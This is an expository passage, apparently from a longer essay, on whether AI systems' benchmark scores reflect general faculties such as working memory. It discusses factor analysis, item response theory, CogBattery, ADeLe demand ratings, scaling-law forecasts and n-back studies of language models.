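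*score*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ × *g*ᵢ + *error*ᵢⱼ

where *g* is the system's standing on the factor and *λ*, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on it. If the researcher puts all the scores on a common scale, two tests that share nothing but the factor correlate at the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of .9, .8 and .7 should therefore correlate at .72, .63 and .56. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 81, 64 and 49 per cent, or about 65 per cent on average.

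The researcher must then decide how many factors to keep. A common procedure, parallel analysis, generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors stronger than those in the random data. With two or more factors, many different sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well, just as a surveyor can describe the same town by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west. Researchers usually pick a set in which each test loads mainly on one factor. They name each factor based on the tests that load on it, so a name like "reasoning" is their interpretation, not an output of the calculation.

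*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme models of benchmark scores. In one, which the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, every benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others. In the other, a single factor explains everything the benchmarks share. A list of faculties implies something in between. Suppose every test has a loading of .7 on a general factor and .5 on the factor for its own faculty. Tests of the same faculty then correlate at .49 + .25 = .74, and tests of different faculties at .49. The evidence for the list is the gap between these two correlations, because a general factor alone could make all the tests correlate positively.

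### When abilities add up and when they multiply

Factor analysis usually starts from whole test scores, whereas item response theory starts from single questions. It gives the chance of a correct answer from the system's ability, *θ*, and the question's difficulty, *β*. For multiple-choice questions, Kearns uses a version with two more quantities:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

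Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly and *α* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If a question has five options, *c* is .2. Suppose also that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0. For a system with an ability of 1, the fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is .731. Multiplying by .8 gives .585, and adding .2 gives a 78 per cent chance of answering correctly. A system with an ability of 0 has a 60 per cent chance, and one with an ability of −2 has a 30 per cent chance, not much better than guessing. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, researchers can compare systems that answered different questions. The DeepMind group suggests using a model of this kind to score its faculties.

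Most of an agent's jobs need more than one ability, so the model also needs a rule for how abilities combine. In a compensatory model, abilities add up, and a surplus of one makes up for a lack of another. In a noncompensatory model, each requirement of the job has its own chance of success, and these chances multiply. The table shows an example in which paying suppliers takes state tracking and planning, ignoring guessing. It gives an agent's chance of success when the abilities add, 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂))), and when the two separate chances multiply.

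| State tracking | Planning | Abilities add | Chances multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 26% |
| 5 | −1 | 98% | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 70% |

If abilities add, the agents in the first two rows are equally good, but if chances multiply, the balanced agent succeeds about twice as often as the lopsided one. The models also differ on how best to improve the lopsided agent. Two more points of either ability help equally in the additive model, but in the multiplicative model, two more points of planning raise its success rate by 44 percentage points and two more points of state tracking raise it by only one. Researchers have also applied a two-ability model to planning itself.

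*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the overall score of Hendrycks and colleagues because averaging its ten components lets high scores offset low ones. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but nothing for storing new long-term memories, and the zero is not visible in its average of 57 per cent. A true zero on any component would mean certain failure in a job that needed all ten, but few jobs do. A bookkeeping agent, for example, does not need a sense of rhythm, which the list includes under auditory processing. Neither an average nor a product of all ten can therefore describe jobs in general. Someone has to work out which abilities each job needs and whether one can stand in for another.

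### One factor or several

Before the DeepMind list appeared, its lead author had looked for abilities in the test scores themselves. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models from GPT-3's generation on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together the factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in scores, and correlations between them ranged from .22 to .51.

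The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring .70 on a common index of fit where researchers usually want at least .90. The 2023 paper attributes this to the small number of AI models, and a second analysis using a method better suited to small samples produced much the same three factors. The factors' names are harder to defend than the factors themselves, because a toxic-comment detection task loaded strongly on "reasoning" while two deductive reasoning tasks loaded on it only weakly.

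The "language modelling" factor does not correspond to any faculty on either list of ten. Three of the four tests that defined it measured how well a model predicted the next piece of a text, whereas most of the other tasks required an answer. The factor might therefore reflect the type of test rather than an ability, which Campbell and Fiske would call a method effect. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score lower on this factor and higher on reasoning, so the scores do reflect at least two things that vary separately, though "language modelling" and "reasoning" may not be the right names for them.

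With more models and different benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports only one factor. Across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, this factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above .76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also reports one factor, with positive correlations between all pairs of six benchmarks, but some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models. A correlation of .04 from five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.87 to .89.

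Haznitrama and colleagues took their result as a sign that current benchmarks mostly measure the same thing, and adapted three tests from neuropsychology to measure more specific abilities. They paired each test with an outside benchmark that should need the same ability. The results give convergent evidence for only one of the three abilities. In six models, a picture version of a test of abstract patterns correlated .87 with a benchmark of visual puzzles and hardly at all with general benchmark performance. In ten models, the correlations were .43 for spatial working memory and .24 for mental flexibility, neither distinguishable from zero with so few models.

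### Does the general factor stand for size?

Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in studies like these mostly reflects model size. An ordinary factor analysis of scores from 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning problems produced one factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. Model size alone accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor.

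Kearns's structured capabilities model treats size as an influence on capabilities and converts each score, after allowing for guessing, to the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, an improvement from 95 to 99 per cent is about ten times as large as one from 50 to 54 per cent, which better reflects how hard it is to remove the last few errors. With both changes, three main factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The smallest loaded on tasks such as state tracking, for example keeping track of who holds which object after a series of swaps, and mostly the largest models scored well on this factor.

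Kearns's comparisons suggest that size had little to do with this split. An analysis that converted the scores but left size out gave nearly the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The conversion therefore broke up the dominant factor, and a researcher who works with raw percentages may find a more unified ability than one who works with odds. Including size improved the balance between fit and simplicity. It also improved predictions of held-out tests on 12 of the 19 tasks, but that advantage was small enough to be chance (*p* = .64).

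Size does not explain all of the correlation between tests either. When Kearns subtracted the performance that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48. The remaining correlation might reflect better training data, better training methods or a real general ability, and this analysis cannot separate them. The leaderboard's models also came from only 64 architectures, so many of them must be closely related, and a sample of several thousand provides much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

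### CogBattery

The most direct test of whether faculties group AI scores is *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave text versions of 13 experiments from human psychology to 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from 23 families and ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. All but three answered without first writing out their reasoning. The experiments fall into five groups, according to the faculty that psychologists designed each one to study.

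| Group | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeating digits; spotting a letter that matches one a few steps back (n-back); remembering letters while checking sums |
| Cognitive control | Naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word (Stroop); reading an arrow among conflicting arrows; responding to one signal and withholding to another |
| Episodic memory | Learning a word list; rejecting words related to a studied list; recalling who said something |
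| Social reasoning | Stories about false beliefs; questions about what one person thinks another thinks |
| Metacognition | Rating confidence in an answer; betting on an answer |

On the n-back test, the models' errors resembled people's only in part. In the two-back version, the test-taker reads a series of letters and reports whether the current one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters, called lures, match a letter at a nearby position instead. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for lures than for other letters. But for letters that were neither matches nor lures, the models reported a match 32.8 per cent of the time, against 7.1 per cent for people. The excess appeared in 39 of the 54 models, and it was no smaller on average in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters.

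Limited memory is an unlikely explanation, because the earlier letters stayed in the text the whole time. Some models may not have understood the task. Sixteen models gave almost the same answer throughout, but the excess was nearly as large among the other 38.

Other experiments gave equally mixed comparisons. Models repeated nine digits correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for people, but repeated three digits in reverse order correctly only 61 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for people. When a word conflicted with the colour, models' accuracy fell from 93 to 56 per cent, while people's fell from 98 to 93. In the betting task, 37 models always placed the same bet. In a later run with different labels for the bets, most of the models that bet this way always chose the same label, whichever amount it stood for, so their choices depended more on the label than on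 their confidence.

A faculty could produce errors unlike a human's and still affect all of its tests, so none of this settles whether the tests group by faculty. Hou and colleagues therefore looked at how scores varied across models. The strongest component in the scores accounted for 39 per cent of the variance and correlated .80 with the logarithm of model size. After they removed the effect of size from every task, the strongest component still accounted for 27 per cent. They also found a second component, but its makeup varied a good deal with the model families in the sample.

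Next, they tried to predict the scores of model families they had left out. As a baseline, they predicted each test score from the family's general level on the other 12 tests. They then added the family's results on the other tests in the same group. If "working memory" is something the digit, letter and sum tasks share, a family's results on two of them should help to predict the third. Adding the group results reduced the prediction error by 3.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.9 to 6.0, so they may not improve the predictions and could even make them worse.

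Hou and colleagues tried all 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tests into groups of the same sizes as the psychologists' groups. About 15 per cent of these divisions, or roughly 88,000, predicted at least as well as the psychologists' groups. Grouping the tests by the form of the answer gave a slightly larger improvement, 4.6 per cent, but it was just as uncertain.

Hou and colleagues checked whether their method could find groups if they existed, using 100 simulated sets of scores in which the groups were about as strong as they are in people. In 97 of the sets, at most 5 per cent of random groupings did as well as the real one. A result of 15 per cent would therefore be surprising if the models' scores grouped as human scores do. The size of the improvement is a less sensitive measure, because its interval excluded zero in only 26 of the 100 sets.

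The comparison with people is less clear. Among 345 people who had taken five of the tests, correlations between tests in the same group averaged .16 higher than correlations between tests in different groups. Among the models, on the same five tests, they averaged .02 lower. The uncertainty range for the difference between people and models includes zero, so the two may not differ here.

Hou and colleagues say that their result does not prove the psychologists' groups to be no better than random ones. The 13 adapted experiments also cannot show that models lack an ability. Nobody gave the text versions to people, so a difference between people and models may come from the adaptation. The study left out closed models, took one answer per question, and did not check whether the published materials were in the models' training data. The small improvement from grouping also depended on the two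 metacognition tests and one family of models. For an agent built on a leading model that reasons at length, the result is a reason to ask for evidence that a "working memory" score predicts anything beyond general performance, but it does not rule out such evidence.

### Differences between systems and parts within one

Even if a later study found a clean working-memory factor, that would not show that any model contains a working memory. Factor analysis explains differences between systems, so a property that all the systems share does not contribute to a factor. If every agent in a sample used the same ledger tool to make payments, the tool would produce no factor, even though no agent could make a payment without it.

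Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that a latent variable describing how people differ on psychological tests need not describe processes within any one person, and that researchers need separate evidence to claim that it does. A correlation across agents can even reverse within a single agent. For example, agents that take more steps might finish more jobs because better models persist for longer. But any one agent might fail most often on its longest runs, because those are the ones where it got stuck.

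A factor can also appear when no single process is involved in all the tests. For example, three unrelated processes, *a*, *b* and *c*, might vary equally from system to system. If one test depends equally on *a* and *b*, another on *b* and *c*, and a third on *a* and *c*, any two tests share one of their two processes, so they correlate at .5. A single factor with a loading of .71 on each test reproduces these correlations exactly.

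In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed an explanation of this kind for human intelligence, called process overlap theory. According to the theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, and especially often on those involved in attention and control. The general factor summarises this overlap and is not an ability that people use. The theory is also noncompensatory, meaning that a weakness in a control process limits performance on a test even if the person is strong in the more specific processes the test needs.

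The same possibility weakens a conclusion in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues. Because three factors explained so much of the variance, they suggested that language models "might share a common underlying cognitive structure". The factors could equally result from the models being built in similar ways, trained on similar text and tested on tasks with overlapping demands. They would then describe the sample of models accurately but provide little evidence about how any one model works.

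### What a defender of faculties can reply

The DeepMind group can answer that it never meant its faculties to be parts of the system. A memory score measures how well a system keeps track of information, and someone comparing the system with people may want to know that regardless of what produces the score. This is a good defence of the list as a description, but using the list to explain why an agent failed also requires evidence that a low memory score goes with failures on other tasks that need memory. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind accept that researchers still have to establish how the faculties relate to real-world performance. Experiments are needed to test whether a profile of abilities predicts success on new tasks, which it could do without matching any factor.

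A defender of general faculties can also object that the tests don't measure them. When the letters of an n-back task stay visible, the task may not require what psychologists mean by working memory, which would explain why scores on it don't correlate with scores on other "working memory" tasks. This objection may well be right, but then a high score on the task would tell us as little about working memory as a low one, and the defender would have no measure of the faculty.

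A third reply is that real tasks may use several faculties at once. Their scores would then correlate across the board even if the faculties are separate, and simple groupings would miss the faculties. The DeepMind list allows for this, since it describes the faculties as interacting and building on one another. But this reply faces the same difficulty as Fodor's defence of a general memory, because someone has to state in advance which faculties each task uses and whether their effects add or multiply. Neither list of ten yet does so for the jobs that agents perform.

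The 2023 study mentions a kind of data that would help, which comes from altering existing models and giving every altered version the same tests. Altered versions of one model have nearly the same size and training, so differences in their scores would not simply reflect the advantages of bigger models. Alterations might harm scores on both the n-back task and the memory-and-sums task, but not on equally hard tests of knowledge and deduction. If this happened in several unrelated models, it would be much better evidence for a working-memory faculty than any correlation across a leaderboard.

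## Can a profile of general abilities predict success on new tasks?

Even if AI systems' test scores don't group by general ability, a profile of such abilities might still predict how a system will do on new tasks. The most developed attempt at this is ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Zhou and colleagues published a later version in *Nature* in 2026.

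### Rating questions by what they demand

ADeLe starts by rating the demands that each question makes on whoever answers it. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, one for each kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has already appeared on the internet or in a textbook, where a model could have memorised it. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. For example, ten easy additions need no more skill at arithmetic than one, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with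 four options.

The scales run from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three sample questions for each level. In one well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people rated a sample of questions and reached a consensus. Ratings by GPT-4o, a language model, had correlations of .75 to .94 with that consensus, depending on the scale. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate all 16,108 questions in their collection, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks.

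ADeLe has no scale for working memory or planning. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory meaningful for people but "not very insightful" for AI systems. So even if ADeLe succeeded completely, that would not be evidence for the two faculties people most often mention when an agent fails.

### From ratings to abilities

To estimate a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the level of demand on that scale. At each level they keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher, so that this demand is likely what makes them hard. They then fit an S-shaped curve and take the ability to be the level where it crosses 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 per cent of about 3,800 such questions on the natural sciences correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the 62 per cent but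 not change the 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level. Other models' scores don't affect the estimate either, whereas in factor analysis adding new systems can change the factors.

The estimate of one ability can also reflect others. Some questions that rate 4 for natural science also rate 4 for logic. A system that knows a lot of science but reasons badly will fail many of these questions, so the estimate of its science knowledge will be too low.

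The 15 models in the preprint ranged from Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, and all have since been superseded. Their abilities on the knowledge scales depended mainly on model size. Models that write out their reasoning did better on the logical and quantitative scales and at identifying relevant information. They also did better at modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this.

The simplest way to use a profile is to compare it with a question's demands. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system should fail because its second ability is too low. This rule is noncompensatory, since the surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for the shortfall on the second.

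Zhou and colleagues recommend a different method for actual predictions. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees to estimate the model's chance of success on a question. Each tree sorts questions by yes-or-no tests such as "is the logic rating above 3?". They trained the forest on questions the model had already answered, using each question's 18 ratings and its unguessability as inputs. The model's ability profile is not an input, so the results show how much the demand ratings help with prediction and are only indirect evidence for the abilities.

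### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues compared the forests with two predictors that use the question's text. One was another random forest, whose input was an average of numerical codes for the question's words. The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to predict success from the full text.

They scored the predictors on discrimination and calibration. AUROC measures discrimination. It is how often the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the system got right than to one it got wrong, so random guessing scores .5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, with calibration error in brackets, in percentage points.

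| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word codes | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | .84 (1.1) | .81 (3.2) | .84 (4.3) |
| Tasks left out of training | .81 (2.2) | .74 (4.7) | .79 (7.5) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | .75 (3.7) | .48 (11.4) | .69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings discriminate no better than the trained language model, but training a forest on them took 4 seconds, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. The word codes do slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, probably because words that go with easy questions in one benchmark can go with hard questions in another. A system's average score cannot distinguish between questions, because it assigns each one the same chance of success, so it scores exactly .5 for discrimination.

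The averages hide weaker results for some models that write out long reasoning before answering. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings clearly beat the trained language model for GPT-4o (.83 against .74) and Llama-3.1-405B (.82 against .71), which don't reason this way. Among the models that do, the two predictors were almost level for o1 (.71 against .70) and level at .70 for the largest of the study's four DeepSeek reasoning models. The demand ratings kept a modest lead for o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1 (.73 against .68). Leading agents now run on models that reason at length, so .71 may be a better guide than .75 to what the method would achieve for them.

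Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the test questions. The best models still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so the collection had too few questions that these models would reliably fail. They also point out that some benchmarks combine demands in ways that no other benchmark does, so a forest has little to learn from when one of those benchmarks is held out. A larger and harder collection might reduce both problems, though hard tests are becoming difficult to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

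The larger gap in the evidence is that nearly all these tasks are single questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or adapting to events. A rater can read a whole exam question before anyone answers it, but the demands of an agent's job depend partly on what the agent does. A payment is easy for a bookkeeping agent that looks up the balance just beforehand, but an agent that relies on a figure from 17 steps earlier has to account for every change since. A single rating made in advance would have to cover both cases.

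### Measurement layouts

ADeLe estimates each ability from its own selection of questions. An earlier method, presented in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023), estimates several abilities together. The experimenter first writes a measurement layout, a model of how the features of each task affect the abilities it needs. For instance, the layout might state that a longer route to a reward requires more navigation skill, and that an agent needs both navigation and memory to succeed. Bayesian inference is then used to estimate which abilities would best explain the agent's successes and failures.

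Burden and colleagues applied this to object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Their test battery, O-PIAAGETS, addresses the problem that several explanations usually fit the same success or failure. Tests of memory and of reasoning about other minds have the same problem.

In an invented example, an agent in a simulated arena watches a reward roll behind a wall and fails to fetch it. The agent may lack object permanence, or it may be bad at getting round walls. If either weakness alone would leave it a 20 per cent chance of success, the failure favours neither explanation. The experimenter then replaces the wall with a transparent one, which keeps the route the same but leaves the reward in view. An agent that is bad at getting round walls still has a 20 per cent chance, while one that lacks only object permanence might have a 90 per cent chance.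 If the agent now fetches the reward in three of four attempts, the probability of that result is .292 if it lacks object permanence and .026 if it is bad at getting round walls. Assuming the two explanations were equally likely at the start, there is now a 92 per cent probability that the agent lacks object permanence.

Successes need the same scrutiny, because an agent that keeps moving in whatever direction it was facing may find a hidden reward by accident. The battery therefore also needs tasks in which this habit leads the agent the wrong way.

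The quality of the inference depends on the quality of the layout. In the example, a third weakness that the experimenter hadn't thought of, such as poor eyesight, could not show up in the answer. Burden and colleagues warn that researchers often don't know which features of a task affect performance, and that abilities can interact in complex ways within a single task. Zhou and colleagues object that the approach is hard to scale up because experts have to build the model and annotate the tasks.

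The method does not require the abilities to be general, so it can directly compare a general faculty with a task component. For the bookkeeping agent, an engineer could write two layouts. In one, the demand on a general memory ability rises with the number of suppliers handled since a credit note. In the other, each balance change brings a fixed chance that the agent skips the reread. The engineer could fit both to the same logs and see which better predicts the errors in a new batch of jobs.

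### From benchmark scores to agents

Both methods need results from the system whose performance they predict. Observational scaling laws aim to forecast how stronger models will do from the published scores of weaker ones. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built such laws from about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying capability numbers could account for performance on many tests, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. For a model from family *f*, trained with an amount of compute *C*, a simple version with one capability is

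*capability* = *a*_f × log *C* + *b*_f

*log-odds of success on a task* = *w* × *capability* + *k*

where *a*_f and *b*_f describe the family, and *w* and *k* describe the task.

Ruan and colleagues report that they could use simpler, non-agent tests to predict precisely how GPT-4 and similar models would perform as agents. This is the most favourable evidence that general abilities carry over to agents' work, although GPT-4 has long been superseded. Neither this result nor the factor that Kearns linked to model size supports any particular list of faculties.

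Forecasting a strong model's success rate from those of weak models is risky because different curves can fit the weak models' results equally well. Suppose models with capability scores of 0, 1 and 2 succeed at a task about 2, 5 and 11 per cent of the time. One curve that fits these rates closely rises towards 100 per cent. Another fits them about as well but levels off at 40 per cent, perhaps because the other 60 per cent of instances of the task need a file that the harness doesn't provide. For a model with a capability score of 6, the first curve predicts 88 per cent success and the second 38 per cent.

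By 2026, commentators were making longer extrapolations of this kind. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. The two measures show broadly similar trends in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth accelerated by 90 per cent on the index in April 2024, and by 40 per cent on METR's measure that October. Some forecasters therefore use a model's index to estimate the length of task it could handle.

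*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of agents. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths derived from the index were 33 times those implied by OpenAI's figures and 41 times those implied by Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark tasks needing a clear right answer that software can check, while real work is messier. The comparison can't show which step of the estimate failed. The index may predict performance on METR's tasks poorly, or performance on those tasks may be a poor guide to work inside a company. Researchers may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete.

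Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to such forecasts. Lewis argues that capability scores can rank systems, but that an extra point, unlike an extra degree on a thermometer, doesn't stand for the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The objection is serious for extrapolation, which depends on the distances between scores. It doesn't apply to ADeLe's random forests, because decision trees use only the order of the levels, not the spacing between them. It does apply to ability figures such as 4.3, which Zhou and colleagues place on a scale with equal units and a true zero.

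### Monitoring a training run or writing serving code

Company data also show how much an agent's success can vary between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without human help. From 1 August to 18 October 2026, the estimate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

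Part of the difference may come from the length of the tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) does not give task lengths for either figure, but it separately reports October success rates of 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the length thus divided the odds of success by about 1.6. At that rate, length alone would explain the gap between 79 and 25 per cent only if the coding tasks were about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks. That is possible if monitoring takes minutes and coding takes a day, but otherwise something else about the work must also matter. This calculation is rough because the two length bands probably contain different mixtures of work.

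These two figures don't show that agents have at least two separate abilities. In item response theory, a system with a single ability has different chances of success on tasks of different difficulty, so the figures may mean only that writing serving code is harder than monitoring. OpenAI could test the single-ability account further. If a better agent raises success at serving code from 25 to 50 per cent, its odds triple, and the account predicts that its odds for monitoring would also triple, raising success there from 79 to 92 per cent. If monitoring stayed at 79 per cent, or if another agent did better at coding and worse at monitoring, a single ability score would not be enough to explain the results. The test would have to give every agent the same tasks. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents over time, so its figures don't isolate changes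 in capability.

The figures do rule out predicting an agent's success from its overall score alone. The simplest information to add about a task is how long it takes, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts take strongly predicts whether an agent succeeds. ADeLe already includes human time as its volume scale and treats it as separate from ability. To be useful for agents, a profile of general abilities would have to predict success better than human time does. A direct test would be to rate tasks such as monitoring and serving code from their descriptions, predict a success rate for each, and only then run the agents.

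### Does good prediction make the abilities real?

ADeLe's developers believe their results support explanation as well as prediction. A co-author's post, *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, presents the abilities as universal and as both predicting and explaining how AI systems behave in unfamiliar conditions. The *ADELE technical blog* stresses that the team defined the capabilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. This is an advantage over factor analysis, in which researchers extract factors from scores and then name them. Ratings on the 18 scales also predicted success on whole benchmarks that the forests were not trained on, which would be surprising if the scales had nothing to do with why systems fail.

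The ratings could still predict well even if the scales were misnamed. Zhou and colleagues report that random forests with only the six most useful scales predict about as well as those with all 18. They expected an important part of the predictability to come from atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which is an ability. Many of the demands also rise together across questions, especially abstraction, logic and the metacognitive scales. A forest might therefore be predicting largely from each question's overall difficulty, which many of the scales reflect. A researcher could combine the 18 scales into 18 new ones, with different names or none, and keep all the information needed for prediction.

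GPT-4o supplied the ratings, which raises a similar doubt. As a language model, it might give high ratings to whatever language models find difficult, regardless of the rubric. GPT-4o was also the model whose successes on familiar tasks were easiest to predict, but its ratings probably don't explain this, because the same was true of predictions from word codes and from the full text, which didn't use them.

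Experiments could test whether ability profiles explain success or whether the ratings only reflect overall difficulty. A researcher might take one model that is strong in science and weak in logic, and another with the opposite profile, then rewrite science questions to require more steps of logic but no more science. If the profiles explain success, the first model should do much worse on the new versions and the second should do about as well as before. If the ratings only reflect overall difficulty, both should do worse by similar amounts. Zhou and colleagues say that their method allows such counterfactual questions, but accurate predictions on unaltered test items don't answer them.

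Some failures may come from an agent's tendencies rather than a lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring AI systems' propensities (what they tend to do) as well as their capabilities. The bookkeeping agent could have every ability its job demands and still pay an old balance because it tends not to recheck after a change. An instruction to reread the balance before paying could then prevent the error without raising any of the 18 abilities.

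## Do language models have a working memory?

People find working-memory tests hard partly because the material disappears. After an experimenter reads out a list of digits, the listener has to hold them in mind, and they soon fade or get mixed up. A language model's input stays in the context window, and the model can use any part of it when producing each word. Yet models make some of the same errors as people on these tests, so something other than forgetting must explain the models' errors.

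Language models use information from earlier positions in the text through a mechanism called attention, which has little in common with the psychological faculty besides the name. For the position it is processing, the model gives every earlier position a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Units called attention heads each do this separately in every layer of the network. A model can therefore make mistakes by giving weight to the wrong position or by misusing the information from the right one.

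### The n-back task

Much of the research uses the n-back task, in which the subject judges whether each letter in a sequence matches the one *n* places earlier. In 2024, Dongyu Gong, Xingchen Wan and Dingmin Wang gave the task to GPT-3.5. The model's performance fell sharply as *n* rose from 1 to 3, and they concluded that it had a working-memory capacity of about three items, similar to a person's.

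In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that some models had misunderstood the task. They used the same letter sequences and had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one. The table shows how often three of their eight models named the right letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
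| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen 1.5 nearly always named the letter one place back, whatever the instructions said. It couldn't give two correct answers in a row in ten four-letter practice sequences with feedback. If a person did this, an experimenter would conclude that they had misunderstood the task. Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, started by doing the 2-back task correctly but had drifted to the 1-back task by about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back ones, it became more likely to keep giving 1-back answers, so its average score partly reflects a tendency to repeat its own mistakes.

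Llama 3.1 70B clearly understood the task, but it named the right letter only 57 per cent of the time at 10-back. Worked examples of every version from 1-back to 10-back raised this to 72 per cent. Hu and Lewis claim only that poor comprehension and drift account for part of the failures, and their best model's gradual decline still needs another explanation.

### Span tests

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on several of psychology's working-memory tasks other than the n-back, using 30 versions of the prompts. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. The human figures below are rough estimates from published studies.

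| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeating 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Checking sums while remembering numbers | 92–99% | 53% |
| Judging sentences while remembering words | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

If all these tests measured one capacity, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Of the six models, Qwen2-7B scored best on 2-back and 3-back but worst on reversed digits and on remembering words while judging sentences. The correlation between 3-back and reversed digits comes to about −.04. With only six models, these results don't support a shared capacity, but they are only weak evidence against one.

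de Langis and colleagues also tested the models on a card-sorting task, in which the test-taker works out a hidden rule from feedback and must notice when it changes. All of the models did well below the usual human accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent. The study concludes that the models have a large working memory but poor control over what they do with information. Much depends here on the definition. Baddeley and Hitch's tradition treats a controller of limited capacity as part of working memory, so a system with excellent storage and weak control has only part of what those psychologists meant.

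Newer models show little sign of a human-like memory limit on the easier tests. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored near the maximum on all ten, which included n-back up to *n* = 3. They recalled lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, while people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory did little to make their scores more like people's. Software that let the models store only four notes worked better, though their errors still differed from people's.

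### Overwritten values

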